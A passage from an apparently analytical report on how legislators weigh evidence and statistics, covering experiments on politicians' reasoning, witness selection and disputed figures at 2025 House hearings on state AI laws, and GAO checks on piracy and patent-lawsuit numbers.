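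Laziness does not explain how the councilors responded. In a separate 2016 experiment with 718 councilors, those who had to justify their choice of school spent 29 seconds reading the figures, compared with 24 seconds for the others. They may have used the extra time to build a case.

Experience in office seems to matter. Councilors first elected a year before the 2014 survey, 39 percent of the sample, showed no increase in bias when they had to justify their answers. The increase came from those who had served for at least five years. These experienced councilors cited the satisfaction figures when the figures suited them, and otherwise tended to bring up other considerations, such as fairness or staff training. The researchers had not designed the study to compare new and experienced politicians, so experience is a plausible but not an established explanation.

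Legislators constantly have to justify their positions in committee, on the floor and to reporters, usually to someone who disagrees. The experiment suggests that this can push them to defend a position harder instead of checking whether it is right. Other forms of accountability, such as the threat of a fact-check, may work differently.

### Officials who followed the evidence

Other experiments are more encouraging. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) presented established expert findings on three policy debates in a national survey of American state and local policymakers. Republicans were more likely to welcome some of the findings and Democrats others. Lee compared officials who had seen the findings with those who had not, and also compared officials' answers before and after seeing them. Officials who saw the findings moved their beliefs and policy preferences toward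 the evidence, whether or not it suited their party.

Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024) reran Lee's code in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* and obtained nearly identical results. That rules out most errors in the analysis, but it doesn't show that a new sample of officials would respond the same way, or that the change lasted after the survey.

A more recent experiment tested whether the quality of evidence matters. According to Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, 232 elected local officials in the United States read strong or weak evidence on two of four policies. Conservatives tend to favor two of the four, stand-your-ground laws and focused deterrence (a policing strategy), and liberals tend to favor the other two, rent control and cash assistance. Strong evidence came from several studies with large samples, and weak evidence from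 one small study or an anecdote. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it. Ideology had no consistent effect on how convincing the officials found the evidence, although conservatives were less persuaded by the evidence for cash assistance, even when it was strong.

The researchers don't give a baseline for the one-point rise in their summary. The officials who took part may also have been unusually interested in research, since the contact list came from a database of more than 15,000 officials. Strong evidence for rent control raised support for it even though many economists oppose it, so a lobbyist who picks only the good studies on one side might persuade officials as easily as a neutral researcher could.

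The best evidence that research changes what governments do comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments run with the national association of municipalities. In the first, 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much an early childhood program would raise test scores in their own municipality. Each was then told the location and sample size of a real study and could buy its result with tickets for a lottery to win a trip to the United States. On average, they gave up tickets worth roughly $36, and they offered more for studies with larger samples.

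Officials who learned a result generally moved their estimates toward it, and the researchers found little sign that officials favored results that fit their earlier beliefs. About a quarter did not change their estimates at all. The officials valued studies from the United States as highly as those from poorer countries, but the experiment offered no Brazilian studies, so it can't show how much more they would have trusted local evidence.

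The second experiment measured what mayors did. Hjort and colleagues studied 1,818 mayors attending a 2016 convention and invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a talk on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The speaker presented studies showing that the letters work. In a survey of municipal officials 15 to 24 months later, 32 percent of municipalities in the uninvited group were sending such letters. Attending the talk raised the chance that a municipality sent them by 10 percentage points. Only 38 percent of the invited mayors attended, so 100 invitations led to about four extra municipalities sending letters.

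The talk may have worked partly because it reminded mayors that the letters existed, or because a trusted association recommended them. It probably did more than make mayors think about tax collection, since they did not become more likely to offer taxpayers financial incentives. Mayors who could not run again were as likely to adopt the letters as those who could. But reminder letters are cheap, and mayors learned from the talk that they bring in money, so a mayor loses little by agreeing with the research. A legislator who has campaigned against an AI bill would have to reverse a public position to agree with research that supports it.

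### What congressional staff believe

Staff also filter evidence through their own views, even when the subject is their constituents' opinions, which they say they care about. When Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked congressional staff what their constituents thought, every Democrat underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, and nearly every Republican overestimated it. For all five policies in the survey, staff who favored the policy gave higher estimates of support than staff who opposed it, by 17 to 36 percentage points.

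Staff who had worked in Congress longer were no more accurate, and electoral pressure did not eliminate the errors. On background checks for gun sales, Republican staff for members in safe seats were the furthest off, but even those who expected their member to win by only two points were wrong by about 43 points.

Contact with business and conservative groups went along with larger errors, but a correlation can't show which came first. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues therefore ran two small experiments in the same survey. In one, staff read a list of people and groups and reported how many, but not which, had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. Half the staff saw four items, such as a business representative and a union representative. The other half also saw a fifth, a group that had given money to their member's campaign. The first half reported an average of 2.84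 and the second half 3.30, which implies that about 45 percent of staff had gained a new perspective from a donor.

The researchers describe this in their introduction as 45 percent of staff changing their opinion about legislation after a group gave money, but the question did not ask whether staff had changed their opinion. A staffer can learn something new from a donor and still oppose the donor's bill. There were also so few respondents that the true share could be anywhere from almost none to almost all. The average of 2.84 out of four is more informative, because it means that staff, on average, said they had learned something from most of the kinds of people on the shorter list.

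In the second experiment, staff imagined that their office had received 2, 20 or 200 letters about a bill. When the letters came from employees of a large local company, 62 percent of staff considered them at least somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34 percent for letters from ordinary constituents and 29 percent for letters from members of a nonprofit citizens' group. Each group had only 17 to 36 staff, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gaps are large.

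Staff gave the same number of letters more weight when they came from a company's employees, but were not significantly more likely to say they would mention those letters to their member. Staff may assume that a campaign group organized its members' letters, although companies organize letters too.

These judgments matter because offices turn letters into statistics. Staff explained in follow-up interviews that offices generally log every call, letter and email in a database, and that staff often use the totals for and against a bill when advising how to vote. The totals measure how many people contacted the office, which can be very different from how many hold each view. Offices also influence the totals. Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* that congressional offices seek out stakeholders' opinions as well as responding to those they receive.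 An office that mainly asks its allies will collect a total that favors its own position.

### Persuasion or ammunition

The Danish and American results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. The Danish councilors had to work out the answer from raw figures and could misread the data in a way that suited their views, while Lee told officials what the experts had found. If this explains part of the difference, staff memos should give rates as well as counts, so that members don't have to calculate them. Nobody seems to have tested this on legislators.

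Politicians can also follow the evidence and remain just as divided. *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, 2021) compared the factual beliefs of government officials and the public. Officials were consistently better informed, but Democratic and Republican officials were as divided over the facts as ordinary Democrats and Republicans.

Suppose legislators rate a bill from 1 to 7 and vote for it if their rating is above 4. Strong evidence for the bill moves one legislator from 2 to 3 and another from 6 to 7, but neither changes their vote. A legislator who moved from 4 to 5 would switch to voting for the bill. Evidence is therefore most likely to change the votes of undecided legislators, who are often a minority on a bill that divides the parties.

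For the others, a statistic is mostly a way to defend a position they already hold. The experienced Danish councilors chose their arguments this way. Governor Youngkin's veto of Virginia's data center bill looks like another example, since he quoted JLARC's jobs figure without its qualifications. But one can't tell from a veto message whether the figure helped to persuade him or only helped him explain his decision.

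The experiments suggest that legislators are more likely to use evidence as ammunition when they have a position to defend or when the evidence carries a political label. The evidence is strongest for the label, because the Danish researchers changed only the names of the suppliers. Legislators usually know which side supplied a number, so they rarely see one without a label. There is less evidence on how much it matters who presents a statistic. The letter experiment varied who was writing, but the letters contained no statistics, and the Brazilian researchers worked with only one trusted association. None of these researchers gave politicians the same statistic from a company, a campaign group and a neutral office to see which source they believed.

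Legislators plausibly find local evidence more persuasive than foreign evidence, but this is poorly tested. Brazilian mayors acted on research about something their own municipality could do the next year, which doesn't show that they were persuaded because the data were local. They were also willing to pay for American studies, which suggests that distance alone doesn't put politicians off.

### AI policy before the parties took sides

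Two studies deal with AI directly. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. Offices that received expert information engaged 28 percent more than the control group, measured by link clicks and webinar registration and attendance. Offices that received a story engaged 34 percent more than the control group.

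These are relative increases. If 10 percent of control offices had engaged, the figures would be 12.8 percent for expert information and 13.4 percent for a story, which are almost the same. The introduction to *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), a later article on the study, calls the stories "just as persuasive" as expert information. But the experiment measured whether offices wanted to know more, not whether anyone changed their mind. It does show that an advocate without statistics can get a legislator's attention as easily as one with them.

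Legislators in states with less experience with AI engaged more with both kinds of email. That fits the argument in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) that AI was unusually open to cooperation between the parties from 2019 to 2022. The paper draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states and a study of how AI regulations passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Neither party had a settled position on AI, and legislators often deferred to academics and other nonpartisan experts. Advocates could also present a bill as belonging to a less contested area of policy, a tactic the paper calls subsystem shopping. For example, a rule on AI in insurance pricing might avoid the partisan arguments that a rule on police use of AI would provoke.

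About 2 percent of the legislators contacted answered the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. The case studies cover only bills that became law, so they leave out any that failed because of partisan disagreement. The cooperation may therefore have been less widespread than it appears.

Jacobson and colleagues found that the opportunity for cooperation narrowed as lobbyists coordinated, as AI became tied to subjects on which the parties already disagreed, and as legislators moved from studying AI to regulating it. By 2025, many of the bill counts Congress received came from groups that had already taken a side on preemption. During the earlier, more cooperative period, state legislatures introduced only about 150 AI bills in four years, and hardly anyone disputed the count.

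## Do committee hearings supply neutral testimony?

Hearings in the US Congress rarely supply neutral testimony, because the parties choose the witnesses and the majority party chooses most of them. At two House hearings on AI in September 2025, Republicans, who controlled the House, picked five of the seven witnesses and Democrats picked two. Several numbers given at these hearings were wrong or out of date, and nobody corrected them, though rival advocates can correct each other's numbers. Members learned more when they asked witnesses to explain their positions.

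### How a committee picks its witnesses

The chair of a House committee, who belongs to the majority party, invites the witnesses. According to *House Committee Hearings*, a guide from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, some committees try to represent all reasonable points of view, while others invite only witnesses with particular views. The minority party usually negotiates informally for a witness or two of its own.

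If talks with the majority over witnesses fail, a House rule lets a majority of the committee's minority members demand at least one day of hearings with witnesses of their choice, as long as they ask before the hearing ends. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) describes this "minority witness rule" as a rarely used backstop. According to the House Rules Committee Democrats (2011), the majority controls the date and time of the extra day. Some committees gave the minority a third of the witnesses, and others gave it one per panel.

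Some committees also treat administration officials as shared witnesses, who count toward neither party's total. Otherwise, a party that wants a neutral expert to testify has to use a witness slot that could go to an ally.

### Two hearings on AI

On September 17, 2025, a House Oversight subcommittee held a hearing on the future of AI. The next day, a House Judiciary subcommittee held one on preemption, titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" The House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), the transcript of the first hearing, lists Nicol Turner Lee as the only minority witness. The law firm Akin's summary, *AI Hearings* (2025), names three Republican witnesses at the second, which leaves Neil Richards as the Democrats' choice.

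| Witness | Invited by | Main figures in spoken testimony |
|---|---|---|
| **Future of AI, September 17** | | |
| Kinsey Fabrizio, Consumer Technology Association | Republicans | Over 1,000 state AI bills; over 80% of the association's members are start-ups or small or mid-sized firms |
| Samuel Hammond, Foundation for American Innovation | Republicans | Length of tasks AI can do doubles every 4 to 7 months; China added over 400 gigawatts of power in a year, the US about zero |
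| Nicol Turner Lee, Brookings Institution | Democrats | Over 100 state measures enacted in 38 states; immigrants founded 77% of top AI companies |
| **Preemption, September 18** | | |
| David Bray, Stimson Center | Republicans | None |
| Kevin Frazier, University of Texas | Republicans | $6,000 to change a privacy policy |
| Adam Thierer, R Street Institute | Republicans | Over 1,000 state AI bills; 18 of the 25 largest digital technology companies are American |
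| Neil Richards, Washington University in St. Louis | Democrats | None |

The House heard two descriptions of state law a day apart. Turner Lee testified that 38 states had enacted over a hundred measures since January. According to *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), the House Judiciary Committee's transcript of the preemption hearing, the hearing's chair, California Republican Darrell Issa, opened by stating that all 50 states had implemented some form of AI regulation. Both could be right if the other 12 states had acted in earlier years, but nobody asked what either was counting.

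The panel's best-known number came from Thierer, who told the subcommittee that more than 1,000 AI-related bills were "already pending". His written statement, *Adam Thierer Testimony* (2025), cites one source for this, an article he had published in May with Frazier, another of the four panelists. By September most state legislatures had adjourned for the year, so many of the bills were no longer pending.

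Frazier's cost figure came from an interested party, Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups that had worked with the University of Michigan's public policy school. He testified that changing a privacy policy might cost a small business $6,000 in legal fees, out of $55,000 of "monthly revenue and operational expenses". If a start-up has $55,000 to spend each month, $6,000 is 11 percent of its monthly budget and less than 1 percent of its annual budget. Rewriting the policy for ten states in one year would take about 9 percent of the annual budget. The figure therefore supports the argument about a patchwork of state laws only if many of those laws require separate changes. It also concerns privacy rules, which may cost more or less to follow than AI rules.

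Thierer also said that only two of the world's 25 largest digital technology companies are European, and he blamed European regulation. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, had told the same hearing that 32 of the top 50 AI companies are in California, which other speakers accused of regulating too much. By Thierer's reasoning, Lofgren's count would be evidence that California's approach works. Neither count separates the effect of regulation from the effects of universities, investors and market size.

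At the Oversight hearing, witnesses from both sides gave numbers that were wrong or incomplete. Hammond put the growth in American generating capacity at "approximately zero", saying that new renewables had canceled out closed coal plants. According to the US Energy Information Administration, American companies added about 49 gigawatts in 2024 and retired fewer than 10. Hammond may have meant power that is available at any hour, but he did not apply that limit to China's 400 gigawatts. He also testified that OpenAI's GPT-5 could perform tasks that take human engineers two hours and 17 minutes. He did not mention that this figure, from the research group METR, is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time.

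Turner Lee said that first-generation immigrants had founded or cofounded 77 percent of the top AI companies. The number appears to come from the National Foundation for American Policy, a research group whose 77 percent also counted the children of immigrants. It found 65 percent for immigrants alone.

Members also brought their own numbers. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, said he had asked a chatbot how much land solar panels would need to power American AI by 2030, and the answer was 500,000 acres. He said small nuclear reactors would need only 500 acres. He did not say how much electricity either figure assumed, so the witnesses could not check them. When he asked whether solar power or fossil fuels were more effective, two of the three witnesses said they would have to get back to him.

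Members got more useful answers when they asked about positions. Frazier had come to argue that only the federal government should regulate how companies build AI. When Luis Correa, a California Democrat, asked about SB 53, California's bill on frontier models, Frazier called it the "least bad" he had seen and praised its protections for whistleblowers. Ted Lieu, another California Democrat, asked Richards how a company could cope if 17 states each set different tests for the same model. Richards conceded that this would be very challenging and said he opposed only broad preemption. Members learned that the two sides were closer than their opening statements suggested.

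None of the seven witnesses worked for a government agency or for a company that has to comply with state AI laws. Thierer wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to do more of the work. Lofgren replied that the administration's cost-cutters had "eviscerated" it. Nobody from NIST testified about what the agency could still do. Members added letters to the record, including one from Engine and one from Bria AI, a start-up that opposed a ban on state laws, but they couldn't question the senders.

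### What 58 years of witness lists show

Two hearings can't show how Congress usually behaves. *How Are Politicians Informed*, by Ban, Park and You, covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings of both chambers from 1960 to 2018 and sorts them into 18 types by employer or organization.

| Type of witness | Share |
|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 25.0% |
| Business (corporations, trade associations, agriculture) | 17.0% |
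| State and local government | 10.6% |
| Congress itself, including its support agencies | 9.8% |
| Membership associations | 9.4% |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5% |
| Nonprofits | 7.5% |
| Labor unions | 2.3% |
| Others | 10.0% |

Business supplied about seven witnesses for every one from a labor union. The number of witnesses Congress hears has also fallen to about a fifth of its late-1970s peak, so the choice of each one matters more.

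Ban and colleagues then measured how much "analytical information" witnesses give, meaning policy claims that could be shown to be false, as opposed to anecdotes and personal experience. For House hearings from 1997 to 2016, they calculated what share of each witness's words matched a list of 134 word stems and symbols that often appear in such claims, including "data", "estim" (for "estimate"), "percent" and the dollar sign. Federal officials and researchers had the highest shares, and ordinary citizens and religious groups had the lowest. The gap was small. In testimony of average length (1,923 words), an official used about 32 more of the listed words than a citizen did.

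To check the method, two research assistants compared pairs of paragraphs drawn from 100 samples and chose the more analytical one in each pair. The correlation between their judgments and the word counts was 0.6, so the method is good enough to compare large groups but poor at judging one witness. One of the statements it scored as most analytical was "Well, when you say higher costs, higher costs overall or higher costs—". The method also doesn't measure accuracy, so Turner Lee's incorrect 77 percent would have scored as high as the correct 65 percent.

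Committees call a different mix of witnesses when a hearing concerns a particular bill. In House legislative hearings about a bill, the share of witnesses from federal agencies was 7.6 percentage points lower than in hearings without one, and the share from think tanks and universities was 1.9 points lower. The share from trade associations was 1.9 points higher, and the share from membership associations was 3.1 points higher. Ban and colleagues explain that committees want expertise while they are still forming a view, and later want to know who will support or oppose the text. If so, members hear more from the most analytical witnesses before a bill exists and more from the groups it would affect afterward, even though the text largely determines what the bill costs and whom it covers.

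Party conflict also changes who testifies. When one party held the House and the other the presidency, the share of witnesses who were federal officials fell by 2.6 percentage points. The share from think tanks and universities, which averaged 9.3 percent, rose by two points, and the share from within Congress rose by about one. The drop in officials was concentrated on subjects the president had emphasized in State of the Union speeches. On those subjects, officials probably know a lot about the administration's plans, but the House majority has the most reason to keep officials from promoting them.

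Ban and colleagues' results describe witnesses' employers, which are a weak guide to neutrality. Thierer and Turner Lee argued opposite cases on state AI laws, though their employers, R Street and Brookings, both count as research organizations. A committee that replaces officials with think tank staff could therefore get more analysis but less neutrality. The researchers can't tell whether this happens because they had no reliable measure of witnesses' ideology, but they acknowledge that think tanks can be politically motivated.

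Committees also seem to need expert help to find expert witnesses. In 1995 Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science and technology. In the two House committees that had relied on the office most, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities then fell by at least 24 percent relative to other committees. The closure may not fully explain the drop, because Congress cut committee staff at the same time and the comparison rests on only two committees. *Hearings on the Hill* (2024), a book by the same three political scientists, argues more broadly that partisan incentives shape what committees hear.

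### The neutral slot in state hearings

Congress has no official category for neutral witnesses, but many state legislatures do. Witnesses in Kansas and Nebraska can testify as proponents, opponents or neutral witnesses. Texas lets them register for, against or "on" a bill, and Ohio calls its neutral category "interested party" testimony. At state hearings, members of the public can usually sign up without an invitation, so the political parties have less control over who speaks than they do in Congress.

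Witnesses choose the "neutral" label themselves, and it describes their position on the bill, not the source of their numbers. State agencies often testify as neutral to explain how they would carry out a bill. They may know the subject better than anyone else at the hearing, but they can still be interested parties. Trade associations also switch to neutral after winning an amendment.

Suppose an association of hiring software companies opposes an AI bill until the sponsor exempts small vendors. It then testifies as neutral and says the bill would cover 12,000 employers. Its members still sell the software, and it may still prefer the broadest count. Legislators should ask how it got the number, just as they would have when it was an opponent. But they can infer from its change to neutral that the amendment satisfied at least some of the bill's opponents.

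### What witnesses must disclose

The House requires witnesses from outside government to file a form listing federal grants, federal contracts and foreign government payments from the past 36 months that relate to the hearing's subject. They must also state whether they are directors, officers or advisers of an organization with an interest in the subject. The Senate has no equivalent rule that covers all its committees.

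The biggest gap in the disclosure rules is private funding. A university scientist must disclose a related federal research grant, but a think tank fellow does not have to disclose that an AI company funds the think tank, and a campaigner does not have to disclose that their group depends on a foundation that wants stricter AI laws. The form also does not require witnesses to disclose who paid for the statistics in their testimony.

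Even the interests a witness discloses may escape notice. Issa introduced Bray as a Stimson Center fellow who had worked in public health and intelligence. Bray then told the subcommittee that he was also a principal at LeadDoAdapt Ventures and a senior adviser to the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Anyone who read only the chair's introduction would miss both roles. Akin lists Bray among the witnesses who argued for preemption, but in his spoken statement Bray recommended updating existing laws for particular industries and never mentioned overriding the states.

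Trade associations' interests are easier to see, although how they describe themselves can obscure whom they speak for. Fabrizio said that more than 80 percent of her association's 1,200 member companies were start-ups or small or mid-sized firms. A committee that wanted to know whose interests the association represents would also ask what share of its dues those firms pay.

The House has had little power to enforce its rules requiring witnesses to file testimony in advance. *House Rules Which Govern the Committee Hearing Process*, a guide archived in 2009, says members could not raise a point of order against a witness who failed to file on time and could only object to including the written statement in the record. A chair could do more by asking every witness, before questioning begins, who paid for each study they cite and which of their employer's donors would gain or lose from the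 bill.

### Experts who have to agree first

Another approach is to have experts work out what they agree on before they speak. California tried a version of this after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill on frontier AI, in September 2024. Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to lead a group of experts. The group published a draft in March 2025, invited comments and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. The report supported more public information about safety, whistleblower protections, reporting of dangerous incidents and outside assessments, but took no position on any particular bill.

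SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, includes the first three ideas. Before the final vote, its sponsor dropped a requirement for outside audits. Some critics of state regulation liked the parts that matched the experts' advice. At the preemption hearing, Frazier praised the bill's disclosure rules and whistleblower protections. Kevin Kiley, a California Republican who had just mocked the state legislature's competence, found "some decent ideas" in the bill and named incident reporting and transparency. The report may have helped produce this agreement, but SB 53 was also much milder than SB 1047, which could explain both Newsom's signature and the critics' reaction.

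The experts had interests of their own. Li ran an AI start-up, World Labs, and had publicly opposed SB 1047. But the group had to produce one text and publish a draft for others to criticize, so none of its leaders could simply present the most favorable evidence for one side. However, a group that must agree may leave out whatever its members dispute. The California report mostly gave principles and did not settle any of the disputed statistics about AI laws.

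Joint fact-finding applies the same idea to statistics. The opposing sides choose experts together and agree on the questions, definitions and methods before anyone collects data. If supporters and opponents of preemption had done this in 2025, they would have had to decide what counts as a state AI law before either side knew which definition would help it. Most of the evidence for joint fact-finding comes from case studies, many of them of environmental disputes. These may overstate its effectiveness, because sides willing to cooperate are probably easier to reconcile anyway.

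Courts in Australia and England use a related method, concurrent expert evidence. The experts for each side meet before the trial and write a joint statement of where they agree and disagree, and why. They then give evidence together at the trial, where the judge and lawyers can put the same question to all of them. The legal scholar Hazel Genn evaluated a pilot in Manchester in 2012 and found that judges, lawyers and experts mostly liked the procedure and thought it saved time. The pilot covered few cases, and these opinions don't show that the judges' decisions became more accurate. Committees would also find the method harder to use, because a judge can order both sides' experts to meet, while a chair can invite more experts who agree with the majority.

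Issa tried something similar at the end of the preemption hearing, asking questions to find points on which all four witnesses agreed. He asked Richards whether states could still protect their citizens if a federal law preserved the common law, the rules judges develop through their decisions. Richards replied that states should also be able to keep experimenting with their own laws. Issa said, "I fully agree with you," though the preemption he favored would stop some of those experiments. If the two had needed to sign a joint statement, one of them would probably have objected.

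## Do legislative research services improve the facts?

Legislative research services are good at finding out that a number has no basis, but they seldom supply a better one before legislators vote. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, could not trace three widely quoted estimates of what counterfeiting costs American business. In 2025 the Congressional Research Service (CRS) told members of Congress that the count of 1,000 state AI bills included commemorative resolutions, but it did not offer its own count. Experiments in one state legislature suggest that briefings from the legislature's own staff affect which bills members support.

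Unlike most witnesses at hearings, staff in legislative research services usually have no stake in the bills they write about. But they depend on legislators for their budgets, which can make them cautious about contradicting anyone.

### What each office can do with a disputed number

Suppose a senator doubts the claim that states have filed 1,000 AI bills. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, could explain within days where the number comes from and what it includes. CRS makes no recommendations. It answers individual requests confidentially and also writes general reports, which a 2018 law requires the Library to publish.

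GAO could go through the bills itself and publish a new count and recommendations, but its studies often take a year or more. It works mainly for committees, so a senator without a committee chair's support might wait a long time.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) would be little help with the bill count, because its main job is to estimate what a bill would cost the federal government. If the senator's committee approved a bill to preempt state AI laws, CBO would probably add to its estimate that preemption imposes a duty on the states but costs them little, since a state need not spend anything to stop enforcing a law. CBO also reports whether a bill's duties on private companies would cost more than a set amount a year, originally $100 million. A preemption bill mostly removes duties, so the senator could learn almost nothing about the patchwork from even an accurate CBO estimate.

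| Office | What it can do with a disputed number | Makes recommendations? | Who sees the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRS | Explain its source and what it includes | No | The member who asked, or everyone |
| GAO | Audit the records and count again | Yes, mostly to agencies | Usually everyone |
| CBO | Make its own estimate, if the number concerns the federal budget | No | Usually everyone |
| Office of Technology Assessment (1972–1995) | Study the underlying technology for a year or two | No, it listed options | Everyone |
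| California's Legislative Analyst's Office | Check the governor's budget figures and proposals | Yes | Everyone |
| UK House of Commons Library | Brief members of Parliament on the evidence | No | The member who asked, or everyone |
| UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology | Summarize research in a few pages that outside experts review | No | Everyone |
| European Parliamentary Research Service | Summarize proposals and review the Commission's impact assessments | No | Usually everyone |

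State offices are often freer to give advice than those in Washington. JLARC's staff, for example, ended their study of Virginia's data centers with recommendations and policy options. The Commons Library has published a guide for members of Parliament on spotting spin in statistics, which helps them judge numbers nobody has asked the Library to check.

### Three piracy figures without a source

In October 2008 Congress passed the PRO-IP Act, which strengthened the enforcement of copyrights, patents and trademarks. Lobbyists and politicians had argued for years that counterfeiting and piracy cost American businesses $200 billion to $250 billion a year and 750,000 jobs. The Act required GAO to report on how to measure these losses. GAO's resulting report, *Intellectual Property* (2010), tried to trace three estimates that people had attributed to federal agencies.

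| Estimate | Attributed to | What GAO learned |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses lose $200–250 billion a year | Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), 2002 press release | The FBI had no record of the data or method |
| US businesses lose $200 billion a year and 750,000 jobs | Customs and Border Protection, 2002 press release | An official called the origin uncertain, and the agency had told staff in 2009 to stop using the figures |
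| Makers of car parts lose $3 billion in sales | Federal Trade Commission, according to a trade association | The Commission found no sign that it had ever produced the figure |

The journalist Julian Sanchez had already traced two of these numbers further back in a 2008 article for the technology site Ars Technica. He found the 750,000 jobs in a 1986 newspaper story, in which the commerce secretary estimated the loss at 130,000 to 750,000. The $200 billion seems to have started as a magazine's 1993 estimate of worldwide sales of counterfeit goods. If so, people had presented global sales as American losses and dropped the low end of a range, much as they later counted state AI bills as laws.

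GAO concluded that it could not make a reliable estimate, so it did not replace the three figures. The main difficulty is the substitution rate, the share of fakes bought in place of the real product. Suppose people buy a million fake handbags at $30 each and the real one costs $600. If every buyer would otherwise have bought the real bag, the company lost $600 million in sales. If only one in a hundred would have, it lost $6 million.

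The choice of price matters just as much. In January 2010 customs officers announced that they had seized 252,968 counterfeit DVDs, worth $7.1 million at the manufacturer's suggested price and $204,904 at what the agency called domestic value. The first figure is about 35 times the second, and for one shipment of fake sunglasses in 2009 it was 650 times.

GAO also described research that measured how often downloads replaced purchases instead of assuming a rate. Rob and Waldfogel surveyed American students in 2003 and 2004 and found that five music downloads replaced about one purchase. Downloading cut each student's spending by $25 but gave them $70 of extra benefit, so a trade association and a consumer group could both have quoted the study. The survey covered only undergraduates, and Rob and Waldfogel warned against generalizing from it.

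GAO still judged the problem "sizeable" based on research on particular industries, and rights holders could quote that word. *Federal Researchers Point to Problems With Piracy Numbers*, from Public Knowledge, a campaign group that opposes stricter copyright rules, used the same report to support the group's criticism of industry studies.

The check did not get rid of big numbers. According to GAO, one part of the Department of Homeland Security was still using the customs figures after another part had disowned them. Representative Lamar Smith, a Texas Republican, was one of the four committee leaders GAO addressed its report to. In 2011 he introduced the Stop Online Piracy Act and defended it by saying that intellectual property theft cost the American economy more than $100 billion a year. Congress shelved the bill in January 2012 after a large online protest, which was mostly about censorship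 and how the internet works, not the figure.

### Who files patent lawsuits?

In the America Invents Act, a 2011 law that changed the patent system, Congress told GAO to study lawsuits by "nonpracticing entities", which own patents but make no products. The best known of these, which critics call patent trolls, buy patents to sue people. In June 2013, while GAO was still working on the study, the White House reported that such firms had brought 62 percent of patent lawsuits in 2012, up from 29 percent two years earlier.

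Two months later, GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2013) put the share at 19 percent. GAO used a random sample of 500 lawsuits from 2007 to 2011, which the data firm Lex Machina had sorted by type of plaintiff. Companies that make products brought 68 percent of the suits, individual inventors about 8 percent, and universities and research firms less than 3 percent.

Much of the gap between 19 and 62 percent comes from what people counted. GAO found that firms that buy patents to sue averaged 4.1 defendants per lawsuit, compared with 1.9 for companies that make products. If patent buyers filed 19 of every 100 lawsuits, those 19 would have about 78 defendants, and the other 81, at 1.9 each, would have about 154. Patent buyers would then account for 34 percent of defendants, which matches GAO's finding of close to one-third.

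The America Invents Act also generally requires patent owners to sue unrelated companies in separate lawsuits. Before September 2011, they could sue ten in one lawsuit. If every defendant in the example needed a separate lawsuit, the patent buyers' share of lawsuits would rise from 19 to 34 percent without anyone suing more companies. The White House compared 2010 with 2012, so the new rule caused part of the doubling it reported.

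| What is counted | Years | Patent buyers' share |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits (GAO) | 2007–2011 | 19% |
| Lawsuits, with individual inventors added (GAO) | 2007–2011 | about 27% |
| Lawsuits (data from the firm RPX, in GAO) | 2007–2011 | 25% |
| Defendants (GAO) | 2007–2011 | close to 33% |
| Defendants (RPX, in GAO) | 2007–2011 | 42% |
| Lawsuits (White House) | 2012 | 62% |

Some of the rise was real. GAO estimated that the number of defendants sued by patent buyers grew from 834 in 2007 to 3,401 in 2011. It put patent buyers' share of lawsuits at 17 percent in 2007 and 24 percent in 2011, but the sample was too small to show whether the share had grown. Lex Machina classified plaintiffs from public records without contacting them, and some companies hide their links to the firms that sue on their behalf.

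Interested parties on both sides used the study within days. Intellectual Ventures, which owns a large collection of patents, published *GAO Reports "Misplaced" Focus on NPEs in Patent Litigation* (2013) on the day of GAO's report. It called GAO "a neutral and non-partisan observer" and wrote that the surge had little to do with trolls. RPX, which sells companies protection from troll lawsuits, disagreed. Its *NPEs Have Broader Impact Than GAO Headlines Suggest* argues that the number of defendants determines the economic harm, because each defendant pays its own legal costs. RPX has the better argument about cost, but the number of lawsuits is a better guide to the courts' workload.

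Crowell & Moring's *GAO Report on Increase in Patent Litigation Falls Short*, a law firm's note to clients, predicted that patent owners would use GAO's findings against the bills then before Congress. The findings made little difference in the House, which passed the Innovation Act in December 2013 by 325 votes to 91. The bill would have made patent owners give more detail when they sue and made losing parties pay the winner's costs more often. The Senate dropped its own version in May 2014. Members may have reasonably thought that a third of defendants was still too many. But the House concentrated mostly on how patent owners sue, while GAO had also found that software patents, whoever owned them, accounted for about 89 percent of the growth in defendants. GAO recommended that the patent office compare litigated patents with its own records of how examiners had handled them, and the office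 agreed.

GAO began these studies after Congress had passed the PRO-IP Act and the America Invents Act, so neither study could improve the law that ordered it. Nine days before the president signed the America Invents Act, GAO warned committee leaders that reliable data did not exist for several of their questions. Congress left the text unchanged, and the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee said GAO should simply note the limits in its report.

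### What the offices wrote about AI

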